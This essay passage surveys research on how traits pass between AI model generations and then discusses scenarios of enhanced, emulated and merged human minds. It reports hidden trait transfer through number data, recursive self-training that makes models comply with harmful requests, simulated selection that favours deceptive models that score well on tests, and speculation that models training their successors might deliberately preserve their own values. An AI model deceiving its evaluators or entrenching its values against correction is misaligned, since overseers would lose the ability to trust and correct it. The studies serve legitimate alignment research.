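New models increasingly learn from text that older models wrote, so the values of a distant successor may depend on which traits persist through many rounds of this training. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) found that a trait can pass between models through text that never mentions it. A "teacher" model that favoured owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" trained on them came to favour owls too. Students also became misaligned after training on numbers from a misaligned teacher, even though the researchers had removed sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Nature Asia notes that the traits were mostly simple and that the mechanism is unclear.

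Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, passed a preference for owls from model to model for ten generations. They trained three copies of a small open model to prefer owls and had each write number sequences. They kept the sequences containing only digits and punctuation, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated the process with that copy's sequences. When asked to choose an animal, the first teachers mentioned owls every time, their immediate students 55.6 per cent of the time, and the tenth generation 21.1 per cent. The original model never mentioned them in 300 attempts.

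The researchers also measured how far each generation's activations had moved in the teachers' direction. In one of the later layers, the tenth generation still showed 57.5 per cent of the teachers' shift. When they removed the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls altogether, but the shift remained. They then took the difference between the activations of a tenth-generation model and those of the original, and added it to the original's activations. The original began to mention owls, even without the standing instructions. A value might likewise disappear from a successor's behaviour but remain inside the model, and could reappear in other circumstances.

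These three families were not typical. The researchers chose two because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, and a family whose teacher produced very few lost the trait. A liking for owls is also much simpler than a sense of fairness.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tracked seven traits, including flattery, cynicism about people and a superstitious belief in luck. When each model was trained on its predecessor's writing, the traits mostly persisted or faded. In one group of 270 trials, a trait grew markedly stronger in only 12. Growth was also fragile, and in one case adding two examples to the 24 that had first taught the trait made it decay instead. Models in which a trait grew usually became less coherent, and one with the superstitious trait ended up repeating lucky emojis.

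Both studies concern a trait that researchers added. In most of these experiments, each generation started from a fresh copy of the same original model, which had learned from human writing. The chains therefore can't show whether this human influence would fade if successors learned mainly from machines.

Experiments that keep training the same model come closer, and they give less reason for confidence. Roe and colleagues found that traits reliably grew when they repeatedly trained a model to prefer its own recent answers, but not when they restarted from the original model each time. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained two open models on their own answers, which were safe at first. In the worst cases, the models went from complying with fewer than a third of the harmful requests on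 one test to more than nine-tenths. They still did well at mathematics, so a company that checked only their abilities would have missed the change. The effect was worse in larger models, but it did not appear when the models were trained on randomly chosen harmless requests.

Machine-written text can also lose variety as models learn from it. In a theoretical model, *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) shows that rare words and phrases disappear first. If values behave the same way, the customs of small communities would disappear first, and later models might inherit a narrower range of human values than the original texts contained. Developers can slow such losses. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) notes that quality does not collapse when each generation's text adds to the earlier material instead of replacing it.

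Developers will also choose which models to keep, and their choices may matter more than copying errors. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that measured values became more tightly clustered over successive releases of the GPT, Qwen and Llama models, and that companies' later training redirected them. But selection favours whatever the tests measure. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) found that, in computer simulations, choosing models by their scores on tests of good values mostly produced deceptive models that scored well. The results improved when the examiners became more capable and kept changing the tests. The simulated models were far simpler than real ones, so the findings show a risk of this selection method but don't predict what will happen. Selecting among emulated people would carry the same risk.

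Models may also influence which values later models hold. Mazeika and colleagues gave models descriptions of futures in which their preferences had reversed, and found that larger models disliked these futures more, especially when the original preference was strong. The researchers stress that this does not show that models resist changes to their values. But if future models train their successors and act on that dislike, they might deliberately preserve their values, including any that few people would share.

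## Scenarios of minds joined to machines

Language models get their human traits from what people have written, but more capable minds that began as people would have those traits from the start. Such minds might arise if people improved their own brains with machines, ran copies of their brains on computers, or linked their minds until it was hard to say how many there were. Nobody has taken any of these methods far enough to produce a mind greater than ours, so most of what we can say about such minds comes from scenarios.

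A scenario derives consequences from assumptions. We can check whether the assumptions look true and whether the consequences follow from them, but we can't observe the consequences. Extra detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely. If a scenario has ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has only a 35 per cent chance of happening.

It is also easy to drop the condition from a scenario and present it as a prediction. In a 2008 essay in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Hanson said he expected an upheaval "more dramatic" than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On his blog, he called this a bit too bold. In his last draft, he had written only that there "may" be one just as dramatic.

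### A horizon that moves with the observer

Vinge thought people might reach superhuman intelligence by amplifying their own. In one of the posts Finney and colleagues exchanged in 1998, he ranked this tied for third among the possibilities, below both a very sudden takeoff in finely distributed computer systems and no singularity at all. He expected amplification to develop slowly and then perhaps explosively, and warned that it could "sneak up on us" from research that had not seemed relevant.

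Lorrey's receding horizon belongs to this scenario. He held that observers always consider themselves human, with savages behind them and superhumans ahead. As they improve, they see further, and what once looked superhuman becomes ordinary. He thought some people alive in 1998 already found the internet culture of his mailing list superhumanly incomprehensible.

But those people differed from Lorrey mostly in schooling and equipment, and many could have joined the list after a few months' practice. His example shows that teaching can move the horizon, but not that changing the brain would.

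Lorrey predicted that each nation would contain civilisations unable to understand one another, as in an extreme generation gap, with people divided by the "version numbers" of their minds. Those too many versions behind would be obsolete, though he said there would always be "niches and reservations" for them.

So a successor could be perfectly understandable to itself and its peers while unmodified people understood very little of it. Lorrey's claim concerns only whether successors understand themselves and their peers. If people upgraded at different times, each version might explain itself to the one below, and a chain of interpreters could reach down to us. We would depend on every interpreter in the chain but could check only the one closest to us.

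### Ten bits per second

The scenario assumes that machines can make people more intelligent. The most commonly proposed technology for this is the brain–computer interface, which passes signals directly between a brain and a computer. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, has said its long-term purpose is to let people live in symbiosis with AI, because communicating with fingers is too slow.

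In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, the information in ten coin tosses, and argue that our fingers are not what limits it. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so her typing also conveys about 10 bits per second.

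People take in information at a similarly low rate when they don't have to move. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so one record holder who studied it for about 5.5 seconds took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. Our senses gather about a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggested that he could just use a telephone.

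The results so far are compatible with this. Most of these implants record from the part of the brain that controls movement. When a paralysed woman tries to move a finger, electrodes record nearby neurons and software works out which letter she meant. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports a top speed of 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6 per cent of words. By Zheng and Meister's method, that is about 1.8 bits per second.

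Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, and Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) had found no later count by the end of October. Some of them have typed up to 40 words a minute, or about 3.3 bits per second, by imagining finger movements. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) reports that one participant using a speech implant reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with an error rate of 5.8 per cent. That is about 6.3 bits per second. The company's target of 140 words a minute, which Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) describes as conversational speed, would be just under 12 bits per second.

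Moving a cursor gives higher figures. In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second and said this beat most able-bodied people. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that the company improved its software by training it on two years of participants' recordings. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) cautions that the figures are Neuralink's own and that laboratories use different tasks. The choice of task affects the results a good deal. Neuralink says able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, but mouse users in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* managed only 4.78 to 6.37.

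In August 2024, Musk suggested that the rate might reach a megabit per second in five years, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. To reach that rate by 2029, the record would have to rise almost 90,000-fold.

This doesn't prove that there is a ceiling at 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's own table includes 39 bits per second for speech and up to 50 for recognising objects. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking might have much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information*, 2025). Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that existing estimates all come from people using their natural bodies, so a faster internal stream of thought might exist. Even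 then, a person would have to decide which thoughts to express. An implant that picked up every word she considered and rejected would transmit more data without conveying more of what she meant to say.

The rate is also a poor measure of how much a person can understand. A physicist and a child who read the word "entropy" take in about the same number of bits, but the word means far more to the physicist. People today probably make choices no faster than people did in 1600, yet they understand much more. An implant that improved someone's memory or gave her new concepts could therefore extend what she can understand without making her any faster.

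The closest evidence that joining a brain to a machine could improve understanding is modest. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues reported that stimulating the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, improved recall by about a third in a small group of epilepsy patients. That is much less than helping a healthy person follow an idea that was previously beyond her.

Implants currently make it easier to hand work over to a machine. In a Neuralink prototype, a participant who can't move or speak thinks "Hey, Neuralink" and describes a task, and the AI agent Grok takes control of the computer to do it. This could make a great difference to his life, but he understands what Grok did no better than if he had typed the request. If a future implant worked out answers inside someone's head and delivered only the results, she would have excellent hunches without knowing where they came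 from, and her thinking might be hard for even her to understand.

### The meek inherit the Earth

Hanson's scenario begins with an emulation, or "em" as he calls it, a computer model of a particular human brain that is detailed enough to behave as that person would. Someone would scan a brain to record its cells and connections, then run a model of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Nobody would need to understand how the brain thinks, just as nobody needs to read Greek to photocopy a page of it. Hanson set out the economics in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an essay in IEEE Spectrum, and developed them in his book *The Age of Em* (2016).

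Much of the scenario follows from emulations being cheap to copy. Suppose an emulated accountant earns £50 an hour and costs £1 an hour to run. Anyone who makes another copy gains £49 an hour, so people keep making copies until the extra accountants push the wage down to about £1. Hanson expects wages to fall to this machine-subsistence level, far below what a human body needs. People could still live well if they owned property or shares in the new economy, but most could not live on their wages.

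This conclusion requires that people be free to make copies and that they compete. Hanson thinks that if laws banned copying, the potential profits would create a huge black market unless enforcement was global and draconian. He may be right, but that is a judgement about politics that does not follow from the economics.

Copying also changes how people work together. A company could train one worker intensively and copy her a thousand times. Hanson describes teams that are copied together because their members already get along, and short-lived copies that work for a few hours and then end. He expects most emulations to descend from a few hundred unusually productive people. Copies of the same person would form a clan whose members knew each other's weaknesses very well.

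He thinks they would remain recognisably human in most other ways. They would form coalitions, fall in love, gossip, argue, make art and commit crimes, because a copied brain would keep these habits. He compares the change to the earlier moves from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, each of which took people further from human nature, though they adapted. In the book he predicts that poverty and competition would push customs back towards those of farming societies, with more self-discipline and religion.

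If Hanson is right, unmodified people could understand an emulation much as they understand a hard-working colleague, but they couldn't keep up with it. He suggests that a typical emulation might run a thousand times faster than a human brain, so a question that took ten seconds to ask would seem to it to last nearly three hours. He also expects the economy, which doubled about every 15 years when he wrote, to double within a week to a month. He bases this on two earlier jumps in the growth rate, of about 60-fold and 250-fold, but jumps of that size would give a doubling time of three weeks to three months. At either pace, people could understand any emulation they met and still be baffled by the society as a whole.

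The weakest assumption now is that brain emulation would arrive before other kinds of human-level AI. Hanson guessed in 2008 that copying the brain was the best chance of reaching human-level machine intelligence within a century. Since then, AI systems have learned to do a great deal of intellectual work without anyone copying a brain. Emulation has moved more slowly. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

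Critics also doubt that emulations would stay as human as Hanson says. The economist Bryan Caplan, his colleague at George Mason University, argued that owners would select for docility until their emulations were more like willing slaves than ordinary workers. Hanson had already written that if docile minds proved the most productive, the population might be trillions of copies of a few very docile people.

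A deeper difficulty is Hanson's assumption that human traits survive because brains are too tangled for anyone to redesign. Researchers could copy an emulated brain, change one connection, run it for a day and compare it with the original, as many times as they liked. No one could do this with a living brain, and researchers would probably learn fairly soon which traits an employer could do without. Vinge, in a comment Hanson quoted on his blog, praised the essay for avoiding "distracting weirdness" but noticed that the later part became weird anyway. The scenario probably gets weirder the longer it runs.

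### The embryo and the child

An emulation that is copied but never altered remains one person at a time. Vinge worried more about minds that do not remain one person. In his reply to Lorrey, he objected that the word "horizon" suggests the same traveller walking on, when a large enough change might leave no such traveller. He compared such a change to a four-cell embryo becoming a child. The child includes everything the embryo was, so someone could call it an enhanced embryo, but that description seemed wrong to Vinge.

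The comparison with an embryo shows that unbroken growth doesn't guarantee that a self survives. It doesn't show that great enhancement would destroy one, because an embryo has no memories, plans or affections to lose, while an adult who improved herself gradually might keep all of hers.

Vinge's second comparison was with distributed computer systems, which run many processes on many machines. When a website gets busy, software starts more copies of a process. The copies divide the work, combine their results and stop when no longer needed, and it doesn't matter which one was the original. The 64 copies of Claude that translated Bun worked a little like this. Vinge imagined such processes with human abilities or greater, and saw "weird things being done to the notion of persistent identity".

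Sullivan found a precedent in Silicon Valley, where companies form, dissolve and recombine. In the same market, a huge organisation had formed to reach the Moon and then broken up. But employees remain the same people when their company is taken over. Sullivan conceded that if the employees themselves could dissolve and recombine, the result might be "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities", even while an economist noticed only a modest rise in output.

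In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider examined whether a person could survive joining their mind to a machine. Many enthusiasts believe that a person is a pattern of information, like a program, and survives wherever the pattern continues. Schneider objected that a pattern can continue in two places. Suppose a machine scans Anna and creates two exact copies, one who wakes up in Leeds and one in Paris. If both were Anna, they would be the same person, but one can catch a cold while the other stays well. So having Anna's pattern isn't enough to make someone Anna.

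Schneider also imagined a shop that sells brain enhancements, including one that lets customers share their loved ones' innermost thoughts. A customer might buy one upgrade after another without knowing whether they were still the same person. Schneider did not claim to know how much enhancement a person could survive, but she argued that merging with AI could amount to suicide and that people should be very cautious while the question remains open.

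Derek Parfit had suggested a different response in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that what matters in survival is that our memories, intentions and character continue, not that our identity does, and that they can continue to a greater or lesser degree. On this view, two people with similar wishes could merge and lose little, while two with opposite wishes would lose a lot. The question "Is it still her?" might have no answer even when we know everything that happened.

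Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 and joined at the head, have a natural bridge of tissue between parts of their brains. Their family and doctors report that each can sense some of what the other sees and feels. They are still two people with different personalities, so sharing some signals evidently doesn't merge two minds.

Linking adult brains would also require translation between them. In one Neuralink experiment, engineers adapted one participant's cursor-control model for another by changing only 1 per cent of its weights, and it performed better than the second participant's existing software. This suggests that the two brains' signals for movement have much in common. Skills may be harder to transfer. Jiang argues that one pianist's brain activity would be of little use to a second pianist unless it happened to fit the second pianist's hands, muscles and way of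 correcting mistakes.

### A loan that most of the lenders would refuse

If minds did merge, would anyone else be able to understand the result? Philosophers who study groups have shown how a group's decisions can differ from its members' judgements. Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss the problem in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose that three linked minds will lend to a company only if its product will sell and its managers are honest:

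| Mind | Will the product sell? | Are the managers honest? | Lend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three minds vote directly on the loan, they refuse it. If they vote on each reason and act on the results, they make the loan, although two of the three think it is a mistake. An observer who knew each mind thoroughly but not the voting rule could easily predict the wrong decision, while one who knew only the rule and the votes would predict the right one. The behaviour of a merged mind could therefore be simple to explain even if nobody could imagine being one.

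People may also be able to understand the group without settling whether it has experiences of its own. Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if consciousness depends only on physical organisation, as many philosophers believe, then the United States is probably conscious. Most readers find this hard to accept, but diplomats can predict much of what the United States will do without deciding whether it is conscious.

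Splitting would cause outsiders more trouble than merging would. We lend people money and believe their promises because we expect to find the same person next year. If a borrower split into five and two of them merged with somebody else, we wouldn't know whom to ask for repayment. The minds might have clear rules for this, much as companies have rules for the debts of firms they take over. Unmodified people could probably learn such rules, but their ordinary ideas about character and loyalty would be a poor guide.

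### Competition and the cost of fun

In his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argued that competition among future minds could remove much of what we value, even if each step seemed like an improvement to those who took it. He described two ways this might happen.

In one scenario, minds spend less and less on anything that doesn't help them multiply. Suppose two populations start at the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other spends some of its income on music, jokes and long dinners and grows by 2 per cent. The second population's share falls from half to 27 per cent after a century, and to less than 1 per cent after five centuries.

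In the other, emulated people replace parts of their own minds with standard modules that do the same work better. They buy a module for arithmetic, then others for planning and conversation. Eventually the modules do everything, and Bostrom suggested that there might be no conscious person left to benefit. This resembles Schneider's shop, except that people who refuse to buy are outcompeted by those who do.

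Bostrom considered the reply that fun may help minds compete. Humour and art perhaps evolved partly because they are hard to fake and so show that a mind is able. He answered that future minds might prove their abilities more efficiently, for instance by letting others inspect how they work. He thought that preventing the bad outcomes might take a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, which could tax or restrict the minds that cared only about growth. That would stop the competition, but people would have to trust the singleton.

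Others doubt that growth and values conflict so much. In 2012 Carl Shulman argued that a civilisation that cared about happiness could spread through space almost as fast as one that didn't, because it could expand first and spend most of its resources on happy lives later. Paul Christiano made the related argument the next year that minds with very different ultimate aims have the same reason to gather resources now, so competition should favour patience more than any particular aim. These are good replies to the first scenario, provided that minds can keep their aims intact while they wait, but they do little against the second, in which minds lose their values by replacing the parts that held them.

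In this calculation, the population that enjoys music also grows. After five centuries it is nearly 20,000 times larger than when it started, although it makes up less than 1 per cent of the total. It disappears only if the faster growers can take the land, energy or computing power it needs. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest where resources are scarce and nobody enforces property rights.

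The minds in his second scenario might be easier for outsiders to understand than emulated people would be. Standard modules sold in a market need interfaces, as aircraft parts do, so engineers could study each module separately and predict how a new combination would behave. The minds they studied would no longer fall in love or gossip, and might have no view of themselves.
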